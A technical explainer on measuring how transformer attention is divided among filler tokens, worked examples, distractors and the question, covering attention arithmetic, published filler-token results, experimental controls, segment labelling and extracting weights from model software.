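# Measuring how much attention a transformer gives to filler, examples, distractors and the question

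## Attention weights, and what filler, padding and distractor tokens are

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a prompt and predicts the text that follows, piece by piece. Its attention mechanism brings information from one place in the text to another, using numbers called attention weights that researchers can record while the model runs. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1. Adding up the shares on each part of a prompt (the system prompt with its general instructions, the worked examples, the question, the answer label) gives a rough map of where the model gets its information when it answers.

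Much of the recent interest in attention maps comes from prompts that contain text irrelevant to the problem. Some models answer certain questions better when a row of dots precedes the answer, while other irrelevant text makes their answers worse. Working out what the dots contribute first requires knowing how attention weights are computed, what they multiply, and which tokens can receive any weight.

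### How a head computes its weights

A model processes text as tokens, which are short strings, often a word or a piece of a word and sometimes a single punctuation mark. Different models split text differently. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested prompts with dots and counting sequences on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and reports that a dot with its space is one token while the numeral 5 takes two. In that paper, "a hundred filler tokens" therefore means a hundred dots or numbers, which need not be a hundred model tokens.

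Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model, and passes through a stack of layers (about 60 in DeepSeek V3). Each layer adds its result to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

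The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. At each position, a head uses its own learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another together determine how much attention weight the first position gives the second. The value is the content that the head copies.

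Write $q_t$ for the query at position $t$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value at position $i$, and $d$ for the number of entries in a query or key. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $i$ is

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad i \le t.$$

The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the score of position $i$. The softmax then takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results sum to 1. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to help training. The dot product of two random vectors with $d$ entries of variance 1 has variance $d$, so without the division scores would tend to grow with $d$. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer,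 suggests that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

The sum in the denominator stops at $t$ because a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Implementations usually enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

With the weights in hand, the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by a learned output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position:

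$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i.$$

Elhage and colleagues split this arithmetic into two parts. The queries and keys produce the attention weights, which determine only which positions a head copies from. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies and how that information is written to the destination position.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

If a head at the last of the three tokens "Mozart died aged" has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for them, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table shows variations of this example. Its last two rows add a token before "aged" and leave the other scores unchanged.

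| Case | Mozart | died | aged | extra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
| All three scores lower by 10 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
| All three scores equal to −10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Extra token with score −∞ (masked) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Extra token with score 0 (unmasked) | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Lowering all the attention scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a head can attend to only three tokens and all match equally badly, each still gets a third of the weight. The weights are positive and sum to one (Vig and Belinkov, 2019, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*), even for a head with nothing useful to retrieve. Such a head can contribute little only if its weight lands on a token whose value vector contributes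 little. This "attention sink" is often the first token, which drew 57% of all attention in Vig and Belinkov's measurements of GPT-2 small.

The last row shows why a long stretch of text can receive a large total attention weight merely because it is long. The dot scored no higher than the weakest word, yet it received 8% of the weight, which left less for the other tokens. A hundred such dots would together receive 90%, even though "Mozart" would still have more than seven times the weight of any single dot.

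### Padding, filler, examples and distractors

To run several prompts at once, software adds dummy tokens, called padding, to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. It then masks the padding, which therefore gets zero attention weight and doesn't change the other weights, as in the fourth row of the table. If a researcher finds attention on padding tokens, the mask is faulty.

Filler tokens are ordinary, unmasked tokens that carry no information about the problem, such as the dots in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? . . . . . Answer:". Brauer and colleagues used dots, counting sequences and runs of the alphabet. Filler can still affect the model's answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of animal or fruit names reduced the multiplication accuracy of Qwen3-235B, another large open model, to almost zero.

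Theorists often write "padding" for what this report calls filler. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, define a padded transformer as one that receives its input with blank tokens appended and runs on the full string. Those blanks take part in attention, so they are filler. Pause tokens are similar: they are special symbols that developers add to the vocabulary and train the model to use. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) groups them with filler as tokens that are uninformative in themselves but increase the computation the model performs before it answers.

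Few-shot examples are solved problems placed before the question. They carry information about the task and the form of the answer, but not the solution to the new question. Examples and filler can be hard to separate in practice. Brauer and colleagues gave their models five examples, each with its own filler, so a dot in one of their prompts may be part of an example or may come between the new question and its answer, and only a dot in the latter position can use information from that question.

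A distractor is text that looks relevant but does not help. "Haydn died at 77", placed before the Mozart question, would be a distractor because it mentions a composer, a death and an age, but the right answer (35 + 93 = 128) uses none of it. Its keys should resemble those of useful text because its words do, which would explain a high weight on it. A high weight on a dot needs another explanation, because the dot's content gives a head nothing to copy.

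### How a filler position can carry information

An attention head computes what it copies from a position using the residual stream there, which soon holds more than the token itself. At the position of a dot, heads in the first layer can give weight to the words of the question and add what they copy to the dot's residual stream. The feed-forward part then transforms the sum, and the next layer repeats the process with the updated streams. At every layer, the model stores each position's keys and values in the KV cache, and all later positions read from it. By the middle of the network, the dot's position may hold the age at which Mozart died, and the answer position, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, can copy it from there.

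This depends on order, because the causal mask prevents a dot that comes before the question from attending to it. Brauer and colleagues found that filler before the question gave no gain on their tasks. This result fits the account, but does not by itself prove that dots after the question store anything.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) give the clearest worked example in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained a small transformer with 4 layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short tuples of digits, and the task is to tell whether any three of them sum to zero in every place, modulo 10. For A = (0,5), B = (7,5), C = (2,2) and D = (1,3), the answer is yes, because B, C and D sum to (10,10), which is (0,0) modulo 10.

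With dots after the input, the network can share out the work:

1. In one layer, each dot attends to one pair of inputs and forms their sum. The dot for C and D now holds (3,5).
2. In the following layer, each dot attends to all the inputs again and checks for a third tuple that completes its sum to zero. The dot for C and D finds B.
3. The answer position attends to the dots and outputs "True" if any of them has found a match.

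Four inputs make six pairs, but fourteen make 91 pairs and 364 triples, which is a lot for one position to process with six heads per layer. On lists of twelve, the model with dots reached 100% accuracy, while the model without them stayed at 66%, close to guessing.

Pfau and colleagues also looked for evidence that the model used the dots for computation. They froze a model trained with dots and retrained only its final attention layer, letting that layer attend to fewer and fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available and reached 98% with 60% of them. An efficient algorithm would need about that many, since the prompts had roughly twice as many dots as pairs. As a control, they repeated the procedure on an easier version of the puzzle, which a model can solve without filler, and found that 2% of the dots sufficed.

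A transformer may not learn to use filler this way, even though it can. The small models succeeded only when their training data also contained written solutions that split into independent pair sums. When trained on dots alone, they scored 71%, no better than with no dots. In eight of nine runs, what they learned from solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results did not transfer to dots.

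### More width, but no more depth

Adding three hundred dots after a question gives a model three hundred more positions at which to compute, but not a longer chain of steps. At layer 10, a position can read only what other positions held after layer 9, which in turn depended on layer 8. Information therefore moves up one layer each time it passes from one position to another, whether from question to dot or from dot to answer. A model with 60 layers has 60 rounds of attention between the question and its answer, with or without filler.

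Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps, avoids the limit because a result that took all 60 layers to compute is written as a token, which becomes an input to the first layer at the next position. A filler dot is fixed in advance, so it carries no result back to the first layer. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, a forum post on the dot-by-dot experiments, compares filler to making a model's layers larger and chain of thought to adding more layers.

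Complexity theory makes this precise with the class TC<sup>0</sup>. It contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs, can solve with a fixed number of gate levels, however long the input. The number of gates can grow with the input's length, but no faster than some power of it. Informally, these problems break up into many small pieces that can be solved in parallel and combined in a fixed number of rounds.

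Pfau and colleagues start from an earlier proof that a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit can reproduce what a transformer computes in a single prediction. Suppose the circuit needs $N^3$ gates for $N$ tokens. Adding $n^2$ dots to a prompt of $n$ tokens makes $N$ about $n^2$ and the gate count about $n^6$. The circuit is much wider, but its size is still polynomial in $n$ and its depth hasn't changed, so any problem the transformer solves with the dots is in TC<sup>0</sup>. If standard conjectures hold, deciding whether two points in a network are connected is outside TC<sup>0</sup>, so no polynomial number of dots lets a transformer solve it, though a long enough chain of thought does.

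Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough filler, transformers of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC<sup>0</sup>. Their construction represents a problem as a logical statement about the input, such as "there are positions i, j and k whose tuples sum to zero", which has three variables. For an input of length $n$, the model can use $n^k$ filler tokens to assign one token to each possible setting of $k$ variables. Each layer then works out one level of the statement at all the filler tokens at once. Adding filler therefore allows more variables, but deeper nesting still requires more layers. To go beyond TC<sup>0</sup>, Merrill and Sabharwal have to run a block of layers repeatedly.

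Their proof assumes an idealized head that gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to softmax attention, provided that the sharpness of the softmax can vary with input length. It also finds that numerical precision matters more than the type of attention. If the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow, filler brings a transformer only up to AC<sup>0</sup>, a smaller class without majority gates. Real models have fixed precision and a bounded context, so none of these theorems predicts what DeepSeek V3 will do with a hundred dots, but the argument about layers still applies to it.

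Even so, filler could help with problems that look sequential to a person, as long as the shortest workable chain fits into the network. A reply to the forum post suggests that a step which normally takes many layers might fit into three if the model can spread it over several filler positions, which would leave layers free for the steps that follow. The results of Brauer and colleagues are consistent with this. Their largest gains came on a task with an obvious chain: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

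They also decoded the residual stream of DeepSeek V3 on this task, using 500 examples in each of three conditions. Without filler, the values of the chain appeared at the answer position, with the earlier ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the same values were spread across the dots but kept their order by depth. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. The comparison was made by eye and covers a single task, but the pattern is what one would expect if the dots add parallel computation to an ordinary pass through the network rather than more sequential steps.

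None of this shows whether a given model uses its filler on a given prompt. If it does, some of its heads must attend to the question from the filler positions, and some must attend to the filler from the answer position. Adding up the attention weights on each segment of the prompt (system prompt, examples, any distractor, question, filler, answer label) helps to check for this. Segment-level attention is meant to measure only which parts of the prompt the heads at a chosen position read from directly, and how that division changes when the filler or the distractor is present.

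## Choosing the prompts and the comparisons

Attention to a row of dots is mainly interesting if the dots change the model's answers, so the first step is to compare the model's accuracy on the same questions with and without filler. Early comparisons found no gain and recent ones disagree, so a published result for one model and task is weak evidence about another.

### When filler improves the answers

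In an early test, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). They found no benefit, according to Brauer and colleagues' summary. A year later, Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use dots, but only with special training data. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, then reported in forum posts in 2025 and 2026 that several large models benefit from filler without such training. On questions that chain three facts, 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%.

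Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in open models, using four tasks that the model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Before testing one-fact addition (the Mozart question), they removed every fact that the model recalled in fewer than three of four attempts, so a wrong answer should rarely mean that the model didn't know the fact.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
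|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | about 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Letter of a capital or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a capital or element | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Letter of a capital or element | Qwen 3 480B | 43% | 47% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
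| System of equations | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition, although it is close in size to the other models. Unlike the others, Kimi K2.5 was trained to reason in writing, and Brauer and colleagues had to suppress this by starting its reply with an empty reasoning block. On the equations, they also let it write the filler itself. It followed the required format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

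Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two-fact addition only slightly, but it turned about 9% of the 1,500 answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong. Averaging attention over all 1,500 questions would mix these two groups with the many questions on which filler made no difference. It is better to store the answer to each question with and without filler, and average the attention separately for each outcome.

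*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tests 13 models, giving each ten worked examples and the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers, and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic, a task that follows one of Greenblatt's. Repeating the word "pause" instead of the numbers raised its arithmetic accuracy only to 52.5%. DeepSeek V3.2, a successor of the DeepSeek model in the table, gained 7 points on multiplication and lost 2 on arithmetic. Qwen3-235B gained on neither, and further training, by reinforcement learning or on examples, did not give it a lasting advantage from filler.

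The same paper compares 17 types of filler on Qwen3-235B, including prime numbers, digits of pi, US states, colours and dots, and finds that their ranking depends on whether the prompt includes examples. Random numbers and digits of pi made the model's multiplication worse without examples but improved it with ten. The types that had helped most without examples did harm with ten. The choice of filler also mattered less with ten examples. At 100 filler tokens, the effects of the 17 types had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 5.2 points without examples. Naming the best filler for a model therefore means little without stating the number of examples.

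Some filler can also change the kind of output a model writes. With animal and fruit names as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell from 90.6% to about zero. The model had stopped giving short answers and wrote very long outputs instead, so attention measured just before its reply would come from a model about to write something other than an answer. Animal names did not hurt every model on every task, as Qwen3-235B got better at counting variables in code when they were added.

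Results for smaller models are mixed. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters without examples in the prompt, adding between 16 and 8,192 spaces, dots, dashes or similar characters. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 64 spaces raised the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B from 42.7% to 53.0%, while that of Qwen2.5-32B barely changed from 95.2%. Jang and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most and report a gain of up to 12.4 points for SmolLM2. However, that gain is the largest from many combinations of filler type and length, and gains don't consistently shrink as models get larger. On MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 4B lost 2 to 3 points with spaces, while the larger Llama 3.1 8B gained about 2.

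Jang and colleagues also followed one 13-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, through training. During most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks before the answer lowered its accuracy on ARC. The line breaks began to help slightly near the end of pretraining, and after instruction tuning they raised accuracy by about one point.

The main result against a general effect of filler comes from *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without written reasoning. Pooled over all its benchmarks, filler had practically no effect at any length. The paper also finds no significant effect on the great majority of individual benchmarks, so averaging alone can't explain the pooled result. On one benchmark, Monitor Poisoning, filler did significant harm. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately. Brauer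 and colleagues chose tasks that break up cleanly into a few intermediate values, so their results are compatible with those of *Think Fast* if filler helps mainly on such tasks. Together, the results give no reason to expect filler to help on an arbitrary benchmark.

### Picking a model and a task

Recording attention weights requires access to the model's internals, so the experiment has to use open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. This excludes Claude and Gemini, which show some of the clearest gains.

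The model should be able to solve the task some, but not all, of the time. Qwen3.5-397B scored zero on multiplication without examples, and no filler helped. GPT-5.5 already solved 98.5% of the multiplication problems without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. Brauer and colleagues simplified the equations for Kimi K2 so that the model would solve some of them, using smaller constants and only the multiplier 2. Kimi K2's result in the table is therefore not directly comparable with DeepSeek V3's.

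Accuracy and attention should be measured on the same copy of the model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on a local server and 99.3% on the same problems through a commercial provider. Large models often need compression to fit on a research machine, and compression can change their behaviour. Brauer and colleagues ran their attention analysis on versions compressed to 4 bits per weight, after checking that filler still improved those versions' performance.

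Every condition has to exclude written reasoning. When Opus 4.5 had to produce counting filler itself, about 61% of its outputs on the arithmetic task contained explicit reasoning. Discarding those outputs inflated accuracy to 67.4%, because the model tends to reason on harder problems and the easier ones remained. When the experimenters instead wrote the filler and "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling, almost no reasoning appeared and accuracy was 57.0%. The provider of Opus 4.6 does not allow prefilling, so that model's apparent gain of 30 points on the same task is unreliable.

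A single accuracy figure can also miss a side effect. In the same experiments, Qwen3-235B was told to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Counting filler raised its compliance on odd products from 0% to 98.8%, but its multiplication accuracy on the remaining problems dropped substantially. Opus 4.5 improved from 33.5% to 44.5% on the same instruction without such a loss. Anyone comparing attention on this task would need to measure both compliance and accuracy to know which change in behaviour accompanies the attention.

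### What each condition rules out

The baseline is the same question without filler, in a prompt that is otherwise as similar as possible. Comparing one filler prompt with this baseline can show that filler improves performance, but not why, because the two prompts differ in length, content and the distance between the question and the answer. Further conditions separate the effects of these differences.

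Testing 10, 25, 50 and 100 dots shows whether the attention weight per dot changes with length and whether accuracy follows it. The comparison uses weight per dot because more dots collect more total weight in any case. The filler also can't be too long, or the measurements would come from a model that has lost track of the task. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU was 67.5% with 512 spaces but 32.5% with 2,048, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

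If different types of filler, such as dots, numbers and letters, have the same effect, the meaning of the characters is unlikely to be responsible. The three types gave DeepSeek V3 similar gains on one-fact addition. Numbers need particular care on arithmetic tasks, since a head may attend to the 35 in a counting sequence because the answer involves a 35. The fillers should also be the same length in tokens. The numbers 1 to 100 take about 200 tokens, so a fair comparison needs about 200 dots.

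**Scrambled filler.** Shuffling a counting sequence or the alphabet keeps the characters and their number but breaks the familiar order. On one-fact addition, scrambled filler levelled off about 10 points below ordered filler but still above the baseline. Extra positions alone can't explain that gap. Brauer and colleagues take it as a sign that filler, whatever its content, must not disrupt the model.

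**Putting the same filler before the question**, where it can't attend to the question, tests whether extra length or unusual text is enough to raise accuracy. On multiplication, "pause" tokens raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5 by 8.9 points when placed after the question and by 1.6 points, which could be chance, when placed before it. On arithmetic, the changes were +6.7 and −1.6 points. The control is imperfect because it also leaves the question closer to the answer. Position may matter in some settings, because Qwen3-235B kept its zero-shot gain on multiplication even when the experimenters blocked the filler from attending to anything before it.

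**The same instruction without filler.** The system prompt of Brauer and colleagues announces the type and number of filler tokens, so it changes along with the filler. Keeping the announcement but removing the dots shows the effect of the announcement alone. Because the announcement would then be false, a neutral sentence such as "there may be filler before you answer" is better, since it can stay the same in every condition. When filler was present, the announcement made little difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 80.7% on multiplication with it and 80.8% without it.

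Repeating the question is a useful comparison with adding dots. Both give the model more positions after the question, but the repeat's positions also contain the relevant words. If a repeat helps where dots of equal length don't, as in *Think Fast*, the model may be benefiting from a second reading of the question rather than from the extra positions.

The answer label should come last in all these conditions. Jang and colleagues found much lower accuracy when filler came after "Answer:" than when it came before. A model that has just read a long row of spaces is likely to predict another space, whereas "Answer:" prompts it to give the answer. They did not test filler before the question, so their comparison covers only the position of the label.

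### When the examples contain filler too

Worked examples normally have the same format as the new question, so that the model can learn from them how to handle the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* puts the same number of filler tokens into each example as after the new question, and its baseline has no filler in either place. With ten examples and 100 filler tokens each, the filler prompt is about 1,100 tokens longer than the baseline, but only 100 of those extra tokens come after the new question.

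This matters more for attention than for accuracy. Suppose a prompt has 240 tokens, of which 25 are in the question, and includes five examples. If a head spread its weight evenly over all tokens, the question would receive the following shares:

| | No dots after the question | 50 dots after the question |
|---|---|---|
| No dots in the examples | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| 50 dots in each example | 5.1% | 4.6% |

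If heads spread their attention evenly, the question's share would fall from 10.4% to 4.6% between the usual two prompts. Most of that drop would come from the dots in the examples, which alone would lower the share to 5.1%, rather than from the dots after the question. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the true split could be different, and measuring it requires the other two prompts in the table.

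The examples in those two prompts no longer match the question. After five examples with dots, a model may expect dots and behave oddly when none appear. Removing the examples avoids the mismatch but can change which filler helps, as happened with Qwen3-235B. A compromise is to use the same examples in every condition, some with filler and some without, and to vary only what follows the new question. This also keeps the length of the example segment constant.

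Brauer and colleagues argue that the examples can't explain the accuracy gains they found, because the examples are arranged the same way in every condition while the gains vary with the filler's type, length and position. The variation with position is the strongest evidence, because moving the filler changes neither its type nor its amount. The variation with type and length is weaker evidence, because the filler in the examples can change too. Even if the argument holds for accuracy, longer examples still affect the attention shares.

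### Labelling the segments

For the attention analysis, Brauer and colleagues divide their prompts into five segments: system prompt, examples, question, filler and answer label. Their published prompt for one-fact addition shows where a finer division helps.

| Part of the prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Markers for the start of the text and of each turn | Template |
| Instruction to answer immediately with just a number | System prompt |
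| "Question: What is the age at which Elizabeth I of England died plus 40?" | Example question |
| "Filler:" and its dots | Example filler |
| "Answer:" and the reply "109" | Example answer |
| "Question: What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" | Question |
| "Filler:" | Filler label |
| The dots after it | Filler |
| "Answer:" | Answer label |
| Marker that opens the model's reply | Template |

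The template markers are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the text a user types. Chat software wraps every message in special tokens that mark who is speaking. A prompt with five examples and a new question has six user turns and six replies, so it contains about a dozen markers or more. Unless the markers have their own label, their attention weight is counted in a neighbouring segment or left out of the total. Jang and colleagues left the template out of their attention maps, which makes the maps clearer but hides part of the weight. The first token of the prompt also deserves a separate label, since it is often an attention sink and would otherwise count as system prompt.

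The markers also determine which token is at the answer position. In Brauer and colleagues' prompt, the dots and "Answer:" belong to the user's message, so with a standard template the model predicts its answer from the marker that opens its reply. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, the filler and "Answer:" come after that marker, as part of the reply, so the model predicts its answer from the end of "Answer:". Attention "from the answer position" would therefore come from a different kind of token in each prompt.

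A reliable way to label a prompt is to work from the characters of the complete text:

1. Apply the chat template and save the full prompt as text, noting the first and last character of each part.
2. Split this text into tokens once, and have the tokenizer return the character range of every token.
3. Give each token the label of the part that contains its first character.
4. Print several labelled prompts, and check that every token has exactly one label and that the segment lengths add up to the length of the prompt.

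Tokenizing each part of the prompt separately and adding up the lengths can give the wrong positions, because a token may cross the boundary between parts. For instance, some tokenizers merge a question mark and the following line break into one token, and a row of dots without spaces may become just a few tokens. Another common error is a duplicate start marker, which appears when the template and the tokenizer each add one. Either mistake can shift every later label by one or more positions.

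Even a correct count of filler positions may not match the number of dots. For one experiment on DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues list 53 filler positions for 50 dots and don't explain the other three. These probably come from the label "Filler:". In the same task with 10 dots, they found that the first addend was most readable at that label, which suggests that they count it as part of the filler region.

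The three positions in "Filler:" are a small part of a 53-position segment, but with only 10 dots they would be almost a quarter of it. Unlike the dots, "Filler:" contains a word and marks the end of the question, and a head might attend to it for either reason. Labelling it separately shows how much of the weight goes to the dots. Another control, a prompt with "Filler:" but no dots, shows whether "Filler:" alone changes the answer.

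## Extracting the weights and summing them by segment

Once every token of a prompt has a segment label, measuring attention is mostly a matter of adding up weights. At the answer position, each head has one weight for every token it can attend to. Summing these weights by segment reduces several hundred numbers to five or ten. Brauer and colleagues did this for one-fact addition, with 100 examples per condition, and kept only the totals for their five segments.

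### The procedure

1. Load the model with an attention implementation that returns the weights.
2. Run it once on the full prompt, up to and including the answer position.
3. In every layer and head, take the row of weights that belongs to the answer position.
4. Add up the row by segment label, and check that the totals sum to 1.
5. Store the totals for each example, layer and head, along with the model's answer.
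6. Average over the examples, separately for each condition and for right and wrong answers.

Let $t$ be the answer position, counting from 1, so that it can attend to $t$ tokens including itself. Let $S$ be the set of positions in a segment and $|S|$ their number. The attention mass of the segment in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ is

$$M_S^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{i \in S} a_{t,i}^{(\ell,h)}.$$

In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, the mean mass is

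$$\bar{M}_S = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} M_S^{(\ell,h)}.$$

*RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this average, along with a version that keeps the layers separate, to study models that answer questions about images. The masses of all segments sum to 1 if every token has exactly one label. A total of 0.97 usually means that some tokens have no label, and a total well above 1 means that some have two.

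Enrichment compares the mass with the segment's share of the tokens:

$$E_S = \frac{M_S}{|S|/t}.$$

A head that spread its weight evenly would have an enrichment of 1 for every segment. The highest possible value is $t/|S|$, so the enrichment of a segment that makes up a tenth of the prompt can't exceed 10.

### Making the software return the weights

Most software for running language models never holds a full set of attention weights in memory. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention process the prompt in small blocks and output only the weighted sum of the value vectors. The result matches ordinary attention up to rounding, but there are no weights to record. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to its Transformers library, also describes basic attention, which builds the whole matrix of weights in memory. Users select it with `attn_implementation="eager"` and request the weights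 with `output_attentions=True`.

Whole attention matrices take up a lot of space. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers of 128 attention heads each, or 7,808 in all.

| Data kept for one 600-token prompt | Numbers | Memory at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| All rows, all layers (61 × 128 × 600 × 600) | 2.8 billion | 5.6 GB |
| All rows, one layer (128 × 600 × 600) | 46 million | 92 MB |
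| Answer rows only (61 × 128 × 600) | 4.7 million | 9.4 MB |
| Five segment totals per head (61 × 128 × 5) | 39,040 | 78 KB |

Filler increases the memory needed. Adding 100 dots to each of five examples and another 100 after the question would double this prompt to 1,200 tokens. The full matrices would need four times as much memory, 22.5 GB, while the answer rows would need only twice as much. Brauer and colleagues' compressed copy of DeepSeek V3 took up 110 to 130 GB on each of three 150 GB graphics processors. The full matrices for one long prompt would fit in the remaining memory, but those for a batch of eight would not.

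One way to avoid storing every layer's attention matrix is to sum the answer row by segment as soon as a layer has computed its weights, then discard the matrix before the next layer runs. Another is to register a custom attention function in the Transformers library, which can leave the main computation to a fused kernel and compute only the answer row separately. Hugging Face warns that such a function needs a mask function registered under the same name. Otherwise the library passes it no mask, and the causal and padding constraints can disappear without an error message.

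The other way is to run the prompt in two steps. A fused kernel processes everything except the last token and fills the KV cache. The researcher then switches to eager attention and runs the last token alone, so each head computes a single row of attention weights. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), which measures attention to long character descriptions, uses a similar method, processing the description in chunks of 512 tokens before following the model's reply step by step.

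Requesting the weights should not change the model's output, but a bug in the Transformers code once caused it to. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected the masking used when weights were requested, including in several other model families that had copied the code. It also added tests to check that the fused and eager outputs match. Two quick tests catch this kind of error. The first token can attend only to itself, so without padding its row of weights must be a 1 followed by zeros. The model should also give the same answers to a few prompts with and without the request for weights.

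### Padding in a batch

If a 540-token prompt shares a batch with a 600-token prompt, the software adds 60 padding tokens to the shorter one. The mask keeps other positions from attending to the padding, but each padding position still has a query, and therefore a row in the attention matrix that doesn't measure anything about the prompt.

If the shorter prompt is padded at the end, a script that always takes the last row will measure attention from a padding token. If it is padded at the start, the last row is the right one, but every segment label has to move by 60 positions. In both cases, $t$ in the enrichment formula is 540. Using 600 would make every enrichment 11% too high.

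Padding rows also affect averages over several positions. When padding comes at the start, a padding token has no real token before it to attend to, so its row depends on how the software handles that case. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that two versions of the transformers library gave different outputs at masked positions but the same outputs everywhere else. Dropping the padding rows before averaging avoids the problem.

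Summing the weights that real positions give to padding positions checks the mask. If the total isn't exactly zero, the mask may contain the wrong numbers. Eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so the mask needs 0 for positions to keep and minus infinity for positions to remove. Hugging Face describes a common mistake of writing 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove", which removes nothing and slightly raises the scores of the positions to keep. With only 100 examples per condition, running the prompts one at a time without padding may be easiest.

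### Four heads and their average

The table shows four invented heads reading a 100-token prompt from the answer position.

| | System prompt | Examples | Question | Filler | Answer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Head 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Head 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Head 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
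| Mean mass | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Enrichment of the mean | 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The mean for the filler is (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.17. The filler's ten tokens make up a tenth of the prompt, so its enrichment is 0.17 / 0.10 = 1.7.

Head 3 gives most of its weight to the question, head 4 gives most of its weight to the filler, and the other two give little to either. The mean is split fairly evenly between the question and the filler, even though no head divides its attention that way. Four identical heads, each with the masses in the "Mean mass" row, would produce the same average.

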